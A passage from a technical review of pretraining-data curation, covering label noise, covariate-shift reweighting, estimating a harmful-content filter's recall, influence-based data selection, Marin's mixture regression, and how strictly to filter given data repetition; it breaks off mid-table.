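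They read the 35.5% as a sign of very noisy labels, but nobody checked the flagged items by hand, and a weak model would be a simpler explanation. An F1 of 0.644 on a two-class task suggests that the model got about a third of the items wrong, so it would disagree with about a third of the labels even if every label were correct. A second method, which tracks how a model's confidence in each label changes during training, flagged only 11% of the same collection.

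The stronger evidence is that removing the same number of items at random lowered F1 on this collection to 0.523, so the flagged items were at least less useful than average. But each figure comes from a single training run, and small collections give unstable results. Shevchenko and Bruches state that targeted removal beat random removal on all three collections, but in their figures for the largest one, targeted removal with confident learning scored 0.0005 below random removal.

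### One label from many votes

When several people label the same document, curators usually keep the majority label and discard the individual votes. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, work out when this helps by comparing a classifier trained on all $m$ votes per item with one trained on the majority labels.

If the training method correctly models how people vote, it should use all the votes rather than only the majority label. With $m$ votes per document, the variance of the learned boundary between the classes then shrinks roughly as $1/m$, compared with $1/\sqrt{m}$ for majority labels, so nine votes would cut it about ninefold instead of threefold. If the method models voting incorrectly, for example by treating careful and careless annotators alike, extra votes may stop reducing the variance at all, while majority labels still reduce it at the slower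 rate.

Majority labels also make a classifier overconfident. A document that five of nine people call harmful gets the same label as one that all nine call harmful, so the classifier never learns which cases are doubtful. This matters most for a safety filter that removes documents above a set probability of harm.

The experiments match the theory on photographs that people label differently. On 108 photographs of two similar bird species, with 39 votes each, using all votes gave lower error and better probabilities. On 10,000 easier photographs, with about 50 votes each, the two methods hardly differed, because people were unanimous on more than 80% of them. The methods did differ on the 441 photographs where at most 90% of people agreed.

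The DCLM team's annotators disagreed on 218 of their 499 documents, so judging text quality seems more like labelling the bird photographs. In both photograph experiments, though, Cheng and colleagues measured error against the annotators' own votes. Keeping every vote helped to predict what people would say, but it does not protect against a mistake that most of them share.

### Trusted documents in the wrong proportions

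The filter's 1% false-positive rate is an average over many kinds of text. Suppose 4% of the harmless documents in the pool are scientific, and the filter flags 13% of those but only 0.5% of the rest. The average is $0.04 \times 13\% + 0.96 \times 0.5\% = 1\%$. A trusted set of 1,000 harmless documents, half of them scientific, would give a rate of 6.75%. This is covariate shift, because the labels are all correct but scientific documents make up a larger share of the trusted set than of the pool.

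Importance weighting corrects the proportions by counting each trusted document

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{pool}}(x)}{p_{\text{trusted}}(x)}$$

times. Scientific documents get a weight of $0.04/0.5 = 0.08$ and the others $0.96/0.5 = 1.92$. The weighted false-positive rate is again 1%.

The price is a less precise estimate, because it now rests mostly on half of the documents. The effective sample size says how many equally weighted documents would be about as informative:

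$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size here is 542 out of 1,000. If only 10 of the 1,000 trusted documents were non-scientific, each would have a weight of 96, and the effective sample size would be 11. One false alarm among those ten would raise the estimated rate by 9.6 percentage points. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) warns that a few training examples, or even one, can dominate a weighted result.

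Real documents differ in many ways, and the variance of weighted estimates can grow sharply with the number of features, as *Stratified Learning* (2021) points out. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) therefore recommends reducing the number of features before computing weights.

Another remedy is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1. In the extreme case above, taking square roots increases the effective sample size from 11 to 88. But the non-scientific documents then make up 33% of the weighted total instead of 96%, so much of the original distortion returns. According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), the best power depends on things the curator does not know, including how severe the shift is and how accurate the weights are.

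Reweighting cannot correct for a kind of document that is missing from the trusted set. If the set contains no forum posts, there are none to weight more heavily, and the filter's error rate on forum posts stays unknown. Anthropic had a classifier that did well on synthetic test passages but poorly on real text, and reweighting synthetic passages cannot make them representative of web pages.

Weighting also fails under conditional shift, when the correct label for the same document changes. If experts labelled laboratory protocols under last year's policy, and this year's policy treats some of them as harmful, giving those protocols larger weights only increases the influence of outdated labels.

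### What 500 clean documents prove

To measure how many harmful documents the filter misses, someone has to read documents it did not flag. The example has 989,110 of these, and 100 are harmful. A person who reads 500 at random has a 95% chance of finding no harmful ones.

It would be easy to conclude that the filter misses almost nothing. But if a share $q$ of the unflagged documents were harmful, the chance of finding none among $n$ would be $(1-q)^n$. The usual upper limit is the share at which this chance falls to 5%:

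$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For a sample of 500 documents, the limit is about 0.6%, which corresponds to about 5,900 harmful documents in the unflagged part of the pool. The filter caught 900, so the sample is compatible with a recall as low as 13%.

Lowering the limit to 100 missed documents would require labeling nearly 30,000 documents and finding none harmful. But a sample that large would probably include some harmful documents, since it would contain about three of the 100 actually present.

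### Working back from the flagged share

The flagged share of the whole pool costs nothing to measure, so the curator might try to calculate the base rate from it. With recall $r$, false-positive rate $f$ and base rate $\theta$, the filter flags a share

$$p = r\theta + f(1-\theta), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{p-f}{r-f}$$

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. In the example, $p$ is 1.089%, so the formula gives $(0.01089 - 0.01)/(0.9 - 0.01) = 0.001$, which is the true value.

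If the curator's tests had put the false-positive rate at 0.9% instead of 1%, the estimate would be $0.00189/0.891 = 0.0021$, or about 2,100 harmful documents instead of 1,000. At 1.1%, the estimate would be below zero. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) explains that this happens whenever the flagged share is smaller than the assumed false-positive rate.

A small test set cannot show which of these rates is right. If 10 of 1,000 harmless test documents are false alarms, the 95% interval for the rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, and the estimated number of harmful documents runs from about 6,600 to below zero. Estimating the rate to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 38,000 labelled harmless documents.

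*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same base-rate problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels a daily sample of content. If only 0.1% of content violates policy, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would make about half of all detections false. The team therefore tunes the model's instructions mainly to avoid false positives.

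The formula doesn't work when a filter flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a language-model judge that detected about a fifth of the failure patterns in automated transactions. The judge flagged nothing in one batch, so no correction could be used to estimate how many failures the batch contained.

The formula works well when the class is common. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) searched police crash reports for a kind of case that occurs about once in a thousand, but applied the correction only within a preselected group of reports, 78% of which were real cases. A curator can use the same idea without any formula by checking a random sample of the flagged documents. Of 500 drawn from the 10,890 flagged, about 41 would be harmful, giving an estimate of 900 harmful documents caught, give or take 260.

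### Letting the score decide where to look

A filter's scores are a poor substitute for labels, but they are a good guide to which documents to label. Suppose the curator can label only 1,000 documents. If these were chosen at random from the whole pool, they would include one harmful document on average and none 37% of the time. Each harmful document found would add 1,000 to the estimated number in the pool.

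Stratified sampling divides the pool by score and draws separately from each part. In this plan, 80 of the 100 missed documents are assumed to lie just below the threshold:

| Part of the pool | Documents | Truly harmful | Labels | Documents per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,890 | 900 | 400 | 27 |
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 80 | 400 | 50 |
| Everything else | 969,110 | 20 | 200 | 4,846 |

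If part $h$ has $N_h$ documents, of which the curator labels $n_h$ and finds $k_h$ harmful, the estimated total is

$$\hat H = \sum_h N_h \frac{k_h}{n_h}$$

Finding 33, 2 and 0 harmful documents would give $898 + 100 + 0 = 998$. The plan's standard error is about 350 documents, compared with 1,000 for an even sample, which would need eight times as many labels to be as precise.

Combining the even sample with the filter's flags would help much less. PPI++, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines, does this by adjusting the share of harmful documents in the labelled sample for the difference between the flagged shares of the pool and the sample. Because the filter raises so many false alarms, this would lower the standard error only from 1,000 to about 960.

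Dobi and colleagues use a continuous version of the stratified plan. A higher risk score raises an item's chance of being sampled, and they divide each sampled item's contribution to the estimate by that chance. They never use the score as a label, so a bad score makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. A small constant in the sampling rule gives every item some chance of selection, including new content that has no score yet.

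Yue and Vance also use scores to choose which comments people label. In simulated audits, their method's 95% intervals were reliable with 250 or more labels. In the worst case, intervals from PPI++ with evenly drawn samples contained the true value in only 55% of audits, because small samples drawn this way seldom included the comments that mattered most.

A sampling plan based on the filter's score is weakest where the filter is most confidently wrong. Even if all 200 documents sampled from "everything else" are labeled clean, that part could still contain about 14,000 harmful documents, which is more than the upper limit that the even sample of 500 gave for the whole unflagged pool. A second signal, such as a keyword list or a classifier built on different features, can pick out suspicious documents in that part. The curator can then sample those documents separately, while still labeling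 some of the rest in case both signals miss the same kind of text.

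## Choosing data by its measured effect on a trusted test

A trusted set can also be used to measure the effect of training data. The curator tests whether training on a document makes the model better at predicting the trusted set, rather than whether the document resembles trusted text. Resemblance is neither necessary nor sufficient for a document to pass this test.

Running the test separately for every document is infeasible. *DsDm* (Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry, 2024) selected from about 217 million pieces of web text, each 1,024 tokens long. Leaving out each piece in turn and retraining would take 217 million training runs, and random differences between runs would hide the effect of a single piece. The practical methods therefore all estimate the effect.

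### The effect of one training step

Write $\theta$ for the list of a model's parameters. The gradient $\nabla \ell(x)$ gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss on document $x$ rises as that parameter increases. A training step moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction, with a step size $\eta$:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta \nabla \ell(x)$$

Let $L_T$ be the average loss on the trusted set. When the step is small, $L_T$ changes by roughly its own slope in each parameter times the distance that parameter moved, added up over all parameters:

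$$L_T(\theta') - L_T(\theta) \approx \nabla L_T \cdot (\theta' - \theta) = -\eta \, \nabla L_T \cdot \nabla \ell(x)$$

For example, a model might have two parameters, a trusted gradient of $(1, 2)$ and a step size of 0.1. A document with gradient $(2, 0.5)$ has a dot product of $1 \times 2 + 2 \times 0.5 = 3$ with the trusted gradient, so training on it lowers the trusted loss by about 0.3. A document with gradient $(-1, 0)$ has a dot product of $-1$, so training on it raises the trusted loss by about 0.1.

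The estimate treats the loss as a straight slope, which holds only for small steps. If the trusted loss is a bowl with a curvature of 1 in every direction, the exact change for the helpful document is

$$-3\eta + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\,(2^2 + 0.5^2)$$

At a step size of 0.1 this is $-0.28$, close to the estimate. At 1.5 it is $+0.28$, so the same document would do harm. Real training also uses optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each parameter, so an accurate estimate has to use the rescaled step.

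Computing a document's gradient takes about as much computation as training on it. Scoring the whole DCLM pool this way would therefore take about as much computation as training the scoring model on 240 trillion tokens, 63 times as many as DCLM's filter kept. Curators have to use a small scoring model, score only a sample, or avoid gradients.

### From one step to a whole training run

An influence function estimates how a finished model would change if one document had counted slightly more in training. Suppose training has reached a minimum, where the gradients of all the documents cancel out. Giving $x$ an extra weight $\varepsilon$ upsets that balance, and the parameters shift by some amount $\delta$ until it returns. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, the new balance requires $H\delta + \varepsilon \nabla \ell(x) = 0$, and the trusted loss changes by

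$$\Delta L_T \approx -\varepsilon \, \nabla L_T^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell(x)$$

The only new part is $H^{-1}$, which shrinks the effect in directions where the training loss curves sharply, because the rest of the data would mostly undo a change there. Suppose the curvature is 4 for the first parameter and 1 for the second, and a third document has gradient $(3, -1)$. The one-step estimate is $3 - 2 = 1$, so the document seems to help. But the influence function gives $3/4 - 2 = -1.25$, so the document harms the finished model.

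For a model with a billion parameters, $H$ has $10^{18}$ entries, so researchers have to approximate it, as Grosse and colleagues did for large language models in 2023. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum, but developers usually stop training a language model long before that.

A datamodel drops the calculus and predicts the result of training directly from the list of included documents. Engstrom and colleagues used the simplest kind, in which each document $i$ adds a fixed amount $\theta_i$ to the loss on the target task:

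$$\hat{L}_T(S) = \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i$$

Under this model, the best $k$ documents to select are the $k$ with the lowest values. Estimating those values by training separate models would take far too many runs, so Engstrom and colleagues used TRAK, which estimates them from the gradients of trained models.

They selected data separately for each of four tasks and trained models with 125 million parameters on 6 billion tokens each. The selected data improved results on every task, and the small models matched a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on randomly chosen text with ten times the computation. For a broader test, they selected data for three tasks together (completing passages, reading comprehension and trivia) and evaluated models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on a wider set of benchmarks. The selected data improved these results as much as doubling the computation would have.

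In Engstrom and colleagues' experiments, a classifier and importance resampling, both aimed at the same tasks, did not reliably beat random selection. However, the classifier that Mizrahi and colleagues trained on benchmark questions did better than no filtering. Engstrom and colleagues also started from C4, a web corpus already cleaned with rules, which left less low-quality text for a filter based on resemblance to remove.

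The documents with the best datamodel values were often odd. For the reading test, which asks questions about Wikipedia passages, they included a garbled advertisement for leather sofas and a dictionary entry that turned into near-identical lines. Some of the documents with the worst values contained questions and answers, yet training on the worst-rated documents gave lower scores than training on random ones. A person reading through the selection would probably have rejected it, so the only reliable way to check it is to train a model on it.

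### Cheaper estimates

*MATES* (2024) spreads a few expensive measurements over the whole pool with a small model, much as FineWeb-Edu did with Llama's grades. The difference is that the labels are measured effects rather than opinions. The procedure repeats throughout pretraining:

1. Take a sample of documents and probe the current model with each one to measure its effect on the loss over a trusted reference set.
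2. Fine-tune a small model to predict these effects from the text.
3. Score the training pool with the small model and draw the next batch of training data at random, favouring high scores.
4. Train the main model on that data until the next update.

A temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. At each draw, a document that scores one point higher than another is $e^{1/\tau}$ times as likely to be picked, or 2.7 times at a temperature of 1 and 7.4 times at 0.5. This randomness protects against errors in the small model, since a document scored too low can still be picked. However, the small model has to process the pool again at every update.

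Another method, which Mindermann and colleagues published in 2022, needs no gradients for scoring. It relies on a symmetry in Bayes' rule. If $D$ is the text that the model has already seen and $T$ the trusted set, then

$$\log p(T \mid D, x) - \log p(T \mid D) = \log p(x \mid D, T) - \log p(x \mid D)$$

The left side is how much document $x$ would help to predict the trusted set. The right side is how much the trusted set would help to predict $x$, which is easier to measure. In practice, a reference model trained on the trusted set alone takes the place of one that has seen both $D$ and $T$. The score, called the reducible holdout loss, is the current model's loss on the document minus the reference model's loss on it. With invented numbers:

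| Document | Current model's loss | Reference model's loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 9.0 | 9.0 | 0.0 |
| Cookie notice | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Chemistry lecture | 3.4 | 2.6 | 0.8 |

Choosing the documents with the highest current loss would select random characters. Subtracting the reference loss removes text that no model could learn, and the cookie notice scores low because the current model already predicts it well. The score is the logarithm of a probability ratio, like the one a quality classifier estimates, but with the current model in place of the pool. It therefore falls as the current model learns the document.

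Scoring a document with the full-sized model still takes about a third of the computation of training on it. If a curator scores ten documents for each one kept, scoring takes more than three times as much computation as training on the kept document. The selected documents would have to be more than four times as useful as random ones to make up for that, unless a much smaller model does the scoring. The trusted set also has to be large enough to train the reference model. With 500 documents, a curator would have to fine-tune an existing model, because one trained from scratch would predict almost everything badly.

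*Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations* (2024) uses models that other people have already trained, so the selection stage requires no training. Suppose three public models score 40, 50 and 60 on a German test. Their losses are 3.4, 3.0 and 2.6 respectively on a German news site, and 2.9, 3.0 and 2.9 on a recipe site. Models with lower loss on the news site score higher on the test, while loss on the recipe site is unrelated to the score. The method would therefore select text from the news site.

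The eight targets in the experiments were three English question sets and a passage-completion test in five languages. For every target, the method selected a larger share of text in the target's language than the pool contained. In a larger follow-up, it beat random selection on seven of the eight targets. The comparison favoured random selection, which used 8.2 billion distinct tokens, while the method's 3.2 billion selected tokens had to be repeated to reach the same number of training tokens.

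However, a correlation does not show that the text caused the score. Models that have seen a lot of German will also be good at predicting the text of Austrian football results, whether or not training on that text helps them complete a German passage. Picking the right language is an easy case for the method, and more of the eight tasks tested this than anything else.

### Learning the weights during training

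Ren and colleagues showed in 2018 how to set document weights by differentiating through a training step. If document $x_i$ in a batch has weight $w_i$, the step is $\theta' = \theta - \eta \sum_i w_i \nabla \ell(x_i)$, and the trusted loss responds to each weight at the rate

$$\frac{\partial L_T(\theta')}{\partial w_i} \approx -\eta \, \nabla L_T \cdot \nabla \ell(x_i)$$

The method again uses the one-step estimate to weight documents. Documents with a negative estimated benefit get zero weight, and the others get weights proportional to their estimated benefit. For the documents with gradients $(2, 0.5)$, $(3, -1)$ and $(-1, 0)$, the benefits are 3, 1 and −1, so the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

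These weights last for one step and give no information about documents outside the batch. Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *DataRater*, therefore trained a separate model with 50 million parameters to produce the weights from the text. If this rater gives document $x_i$ the score $\phi(x_i)$, its weight within a batch is

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\phi(x_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\phi(x_j)}}$$

A language model takes two training steps with these weights. The procedure then measures the model's loss on held-out text and works backwards through both steps to find how changing the rater would have lowered that loss. Working back through as many as eight steps produced very similar raters. Calian and colleagues used eight language models of 400 million parameters at once and restarted them periodically, so that the rater would learn from models at different stages of training. They then used the finished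 rater as an ordinary filter, discarding the lowest-scoring documents.

The rater learned to give low scores to text with broken character encodings, scanning errors and irrelevant content. On the Pile and an uncleaned version of C4, a billion-parameter model trained on filtered data needed up to 46.6% less computation to match one trained on unfiltered data. On the cleaned version of C4, the gains were small, and on some measures the model trained on filtered data never matched the one trained on unfiltered data.

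The 46.6% accounts for the computation used to run the rater but not to train it, which took 58.4% as much computation as training a single model with one billion parameters. A team that trained only one such model would use more computation with the method than without it, even in the best case. The method could save computation overall from the second model onwards, and sooner if the later models are larger.

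Calian and colleagues took their held-out test text from the same corpus as the training text, so if a tenth of the corpus is spam, about a tenth of the test is too. Their results therefore show that a rater can help a model learn a corpus faster, which is a different goal from doing well on a small trusted set. The method could use a trusted set as the test instead, but these experiments don't show whether a few hundred documents would be enough.

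### Marin's thousand small runs

Testing each document with a full training run would take too much compute, but testing large groups of documents is feasible. *RegMix* (2024) treats choosing a mixture as a regression problem. The curator divides the pool into groups, trains many small proxy models on different mixtures of the groups, and fits a function that predicts performance from the mixture. The curator then trains the large model on the mixture with the best predicted performance.

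Older datasets came with natural groups, such as Wikipedia, Reddit and books. As *Organize the Web* (2025) points out, most text now comes from web crawls, which have no such groups, so someone has to create them.

The largest open example is Marin, a project at the organisation Open Athena that publishes its data, code and training runs as it goes. Held (2026), in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*, described its pipeline in September 2026:

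| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Text from 152 open datasets | 18.71 billion documents, 25.25 trillion tokens |
| Duplicates removed | 2.33 billion documents, 2.13 trillion tokens |
| Text removed for overlap with benchmarks | 13.66 billion tokens |
| Remaining text | about 23.1 trillion tokens |
| Groups | 40 topics × 5 quality bands = 200 buckets |
| Small training runs | just over 1,000 |

An embedding model sorted the documents into topics without using labels. A quality scorer trained on labelled examples placed each document in one of five bands. The thresholds for these bands differed between kinds of content such as code, prose and mathematics, so programs and essays were not judged by the same cutoffs.

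Each small run used a different set of sampling weights over the 200 buckets. The team then fitted a regression that predicts benchmark performance from the weights, and used it to guide the weights for the final model. The trusted information comes from both the quality scorer's labels and the benchmarks, but the benchmarks take precedence. If a middle quality band on some topic raises scores more than the top band does, it can get more weight. Held expects some lower-quality text to be useful anyway, because a finished model will encounter plenty of messy text.

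Removing benchmark text matters more here than for most filters. A bucket that contained test answers would raise the scores of every small model trained on it, and the regression would then assign that bucket a larger share of the data. Marin removed any document that shared an exact run of 13 words with a benchmark, but this check can miss reworded questions.

The form of the regression also matters. If $w_b$ is the share of bucket $b$, a purely linear prediction is

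$$\hat{y} = \sum_b c_b w_b, \qquad \sum_b w_b = 1$$

A linear prediction is always highest when the bucket with the largest coefficient gets 100% of the training data, which would make a terrible model, so the function has to include diminishing returns. For example, with two buckets and a prediction of $2\sqrt{w_1} + \sqrt{w_2}$, the best split is 80% and 20%. Buckets can also help or hinder each other, but 200 buckets form 19,900 pairs, too many to measure separately with 1,000 runs.

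There is little agreement on which function to fit. The research institute Ai2, which built the mixing tool Olmix, reports no consensus on how to set up these experiments. In a talk published by Snorkel AI, the speaker says that each existing method comes with a different regression and a claim that it fits well. So a good fit to the small runs is weak evidence that the recommended mixture is best.

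Marin used its mixture to train a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for any one token. Early in the run, Hall (2026) wrote in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that it was matching the team's predictions. The run finished on 5 November 2026 after 18 trillion tokens, according to Dial (2026) in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*.

Training loss depends on which text is in the mixture, so a smooth loss curve doesn't show that the regression chose good weights. Dial makes this point about an earlier Marin model, whose loss was lower because its data contained more code. A direct test would be to train two models of the same size, one with the regression's weights and one with the pool's natural proportions, and compare them on benchmarks that the regression did not use.

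### Overfitting the trusted set

A gradient from a small trusted set is noisy. Suppose the true trusted gradient is still $(1, 2)$, but the gradients of single trusted documents scatter around it with a standard deviation of 10 in each parameter. With 25 trusted documents, the estimated benefit of the document with gradient $(2, 0.5)$ has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 4.1. This helpful document would appear harmful in 23% of such trusted sets. With 2,500 trusted documents, the standard deviation falls to 0.4, and the document would almost never appear harmful.

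Selection makes the problem worse. When a curator keeps the best-scoring few percent of 217 million pieces of text, many of them score high partly because they happen to match peculiarities of the trusted documents, so their measured benefit on that trusted set is too high. Engstrom and colleagues guarded against this by using one part of each task's examples to choose data and the rest for testing. Any method in this family needs this separation.

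Choosing among mixtures carries the same risk. On a test of 500 questions, a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good models would, on average, score about 3.2 standard errors, or 7 points, above its true level. A curator who chose the mixture from the best-scoring small run would therefore be selecting mostly for luck rather than for better data.

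A regression is safer because it combines all the runs. With 200 coefficients and 1,000 runs, the typical error of its predictions for the mixtures it has seen is $\sqrt{200/1000}$, or 45%, of the error of a single run. But the recommended mixture is usually not one of these. Searching for the highest prediction anywhere tends to lead to unusual mixtures, where the regression has little data and larger errors.

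### When a document's value changes

The value of a document depends on what the model has already learned. In the two-parameter example, suppose the trusted loss is a bowl with a curvature of 1, and the model takes ten steps of size 0.1 on documents with gradient $(2, 0.5)$. Each step lowers the trusted gradient by $(0.2, 0.05)$, so after ten steps it has moved from $(1, 2)$ to $(-1, 1.5)$. Its dot product with the gradient of another such document is now $-2 + 0.75 = -1.25$, so training on that document would do harm. The document with gradient $(-1, 0)$, which was harmful at the start, would now help, because its dot product is $+1$.

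A linear datamodel cannot represent redundancy between documents, because the value it gives a document does not depend on what else is selected. If two pages explain the same theorem, each may be valuable alone, but the second adds little after the first. The datamodel still counts both at full value. Deduplication removes the worst cases, but not different explanations of the same thing.

Methods that update their scores during training, such as MATES, handle the change better but require repeated measurements. Developers also change mixtures between stages, often without measuring much. Marin says it did not plan the training phases of an earlier 8-billion-parameter model in advance, but chose them as deadlines and available data changed. Dial's loss chart for the 535-billion-parameter model marks an update to the mixture partway through and a second-phase mixture later. Ai2 designed part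 of Olmix to let a team revise a mixture when its data change without restarting the whole search.

Small models may also rank data differently from large ones, but the evidence is mixed. Calian and colleagues trained their raters with 400-million-parameter models and found that the best share of data to keep was the same for models from 50 million to a billion parameters. Mizrahi and colleagues tested a wider range of training budgets and found that the best share to keep rose steadily as the budget grew. Calian and colleagues also trained every model on an amount of data proportional to its size, so their tests did not cover small models trained for much longer.

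Small runs can mislead when the large model will repeat data. Marin's average bucket holds about 115 billion tokens. If the regression gives one such bucket 5% of the mixture, the large model will train on 900 billion tokens from it, repeating each document nearly eight times. A small run on 10 billion tokens with the same weights would use less than 1% of the bucket and repeat nothing, so it would measure the value of fresh text rather than the repeated text used to train the large model.

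A curator can imitate the repetition by shrinking the small run's bucket in the same proportion, here to 64 million tokens, but even that may not be enough. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* reports more than 2,000 training runs in which a scarce target corpus made up part of a larger mixture. Models could use such a corpus 15 to 20 times, but the best number of repetitions depended on corpus size, model size and computing budget.

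## How much to remove at a given training budget

A stricter filter raises the average quality of the pages but leaves less text, so a long training run has to repeat them. DCLM's filter keeps 3.8 trillion tokens, so training on 15 trillion would repeat each one about four times. Stopping after the hand-written rules would leave roughly 31 trillion tokens from the same pool, more than enough for a single pass. The best threshold depends on whether training on a good page for the fourth time improves the model more than training on a mediocre page for the first time.

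### What a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff and colleagues measured the value of repeated text in 2023. As *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* summarises their results, up to about four passes over a dataset are nearly as good as fresh text, worthwhile gains continue to about 16 passes, and they end at about 40. If a dataset has $D$ distinct tokens and the model makes $r$ passes over it, the data are worth

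$$D_{\text{eff}} = D\left(1 + r_1\left(1 - e^{-(r-1)/r_1}\right)\right)$$

fresh tokens, where $r_1$ sets how slowly repeats lose their value. With an illustrative $r_1$ of 15, four passes are worth 3.7 passes over fresh text and 16 are worth 10.5. No number of passes is worth more than 16.

The formula also suggests when to loosen a filter. After about 11 passes with the same $r_1$, another pass is worth half as much as the first. If the next-best text is half as useful per token as the best, a curator should start adding it at about that point.

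*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* tested this trade-off on documents ranked by DCLM's classifier. Each model trained on unselected text mixed with the top 1%, 5%, 10% or 20% of documents. The top 1% contained only 26 million tokens. Each model was scored by its loss on the classifier's own trusted examples, which should favour the strictest selection. The top 5% did best in short runs, but the top 10% overtook it at about 5 billion training tokens. At 30 billion, the loss was 2.33 with the top 10% and 2.80 with the top 1% (perplexities of about 10 and 16).

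### Too strict even with fresh text

A very strict filter can lower accuracy even when there is enough raw text to avoid repetition. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, rebuilt the GPT-3 filter with its random threshold and trained models with 1.3 billion parameters at six levels of strictness, from discarding 41% of documents to discarding 93%. Every model got 40 gigabytes of filtered text, because Gao drew on more raw text for the stricter filters. As the filter got stricter, average accuracy on 13 tasks rose at first and then fell, and on almost every task the strictest filter was not the best.

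Gao attributes this to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good guide once people optimise for it. The classifier scores documents by their resemblance to pages linked from Reddit, which correlates with quality only up to a point. To test this, he used a second classifier to estimate how much of each filtered set resembled books. The share was steady until the filter discarded about 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. The share resembling medical abstracts fell earlier.

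The DCLM team got its best results by keeping only 10% of documents, so Gao's turning point does not hold in general. He did not expect it to carry over to other classifiers or tasks. Filtering can probably be stricter when the trusted set is closer to what the benchmarks test.

### When the best images ran out

The clearest early evidence that the threshold should depend on the budget came from models that match images to captions. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) tested a popular filter that kept the tenth of 128 million image-caption pairs whose captions best matched their images. After 128 million training examples, a model trained on the filtered pairs scored 7.5 percentage points higher on 18 tasks than one trained on the full pool. Beyond 450 million examples, by which point the first model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times, the full pool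 gave better results.

Goyal and colleagues describe the usefulness of each band of data by an exponent $b$. The error that training can remove falls as $n^{b}$ after $n$ examples, so a more negative exponent means better data. They assume that usefulness decays with repetition like a radioactive substance:

$$b_{k+1} = b \cdot \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k/\tau}$$

Here $k$ is the number of times the model has already seen the data, and $\tau$ is the half-life. The top tenth had an exponent of −0.18, and the band between the top 30% and top 40% had −0.10. Doubling the fresh data therefore cuts the removable error by 12% in the top tenth and by 7% in the lower band. After four passes, however, the top tenth was less useful than fresh data from the lower band.

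On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, it was best according to their fitted curves to keep the top 10% for runs of up to 100 million examples, the top 20% up to 350 million, and the top 30% after that. These figures are for a pool of 128 million pairs. With a larger pool, each change would come at a larger budget, because a run of the same length would repeat examples less often. For language models, Mizrahi and colleagues found that the best share to keep rises with the budget even when no examples repeat, so repetition can't explain their result.

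### Ten passes over the best tenth

Language models seem to tolerate more repetition than a four-pass rule suggests, if the training recipe is adjusted for it. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) compared DCLM's filtered text with the set it came from, which was ten times larger and had been filtered only by hand-written rules. For the same number of training tokens, ten passes over the filtered text produced better models than one pass over the larger set, across several orders of magnitude of computation.

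The necessary change was to weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step and makes it harder for a model to memorise individual documents. The table gives CORE scores for models with 12.6 billion parameters, all trained on 252 billion tokens of filtered text:

| Passes over the text | Default weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
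| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

Ten passes lowered performance by 6.1 points with the default setting and by 2.7 with the best one. Fang and colleagues suggest raising weight decay roughly with the square root of the number of passes.

Repetition did more harm when the model was large relative to its training text. Fang and colleagues also expect the ranking to reverse when text is much scarcer than computation. A few passes over the larger set would then probably work better than many passes over the filtered one.

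The pass counts understate repetition. Engineers deduplicate very large corpora in separate pieces, so copies in different pieces survive. When Fang and colleagues applied DCLM's filter to a modest amount of crawled text, 33% of the result was near-duplicates. With 20 times as much crawled text, 83% was.

Some of those copies are useful, because good pages tend to get copied. Keeping one copy of each page that appeared at least seven times discarded over 96% of the documents, yet a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a sample of what remained scored 45.8 on CORE, against 44.4 for a random sample. Fang and colleagues therefore propose setting the number of copies separately for each document rather than once for the whole dataset. In a test where distinct text was scarce, giving the best documents up to five copies and the others fewer scored 41.2, against 34.1 for a sample with its natural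 duplicates. Most of that gain came from selecting by quality, since keeping documents above a quality cutoff and repeating them equally scored 40.4.

A curator with a fixed budget can also use small runs to try to predict the best combination of quality and repetition. *InfoLaw* (Liu, Zhou et al., 2026) fitted a formula for this, and its loss predictions were off by 0.15% on average for models with up to 7 billion parameters trained on up to 425 billion tokens.

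### An unfiltered pool with unlimited computation

Mohri and colleagues removed the budget from the question. They wanted to know the lowest loss that a body of text can produce when the curator is free to choose any model size $M$ and any training length $N$:

$$\mathcal{L}^\star(D) = \min_{M,N} \ell(D, M, N)$$

Mohri and colleagues drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from the DCLM pool and trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters. On the smallest sample, they compared the raw text with five filtered versions:

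| Filter | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| At least two common English words | 50.4% | 338 million |
| No excessive repetition within a page | 45.3% | 304 million |
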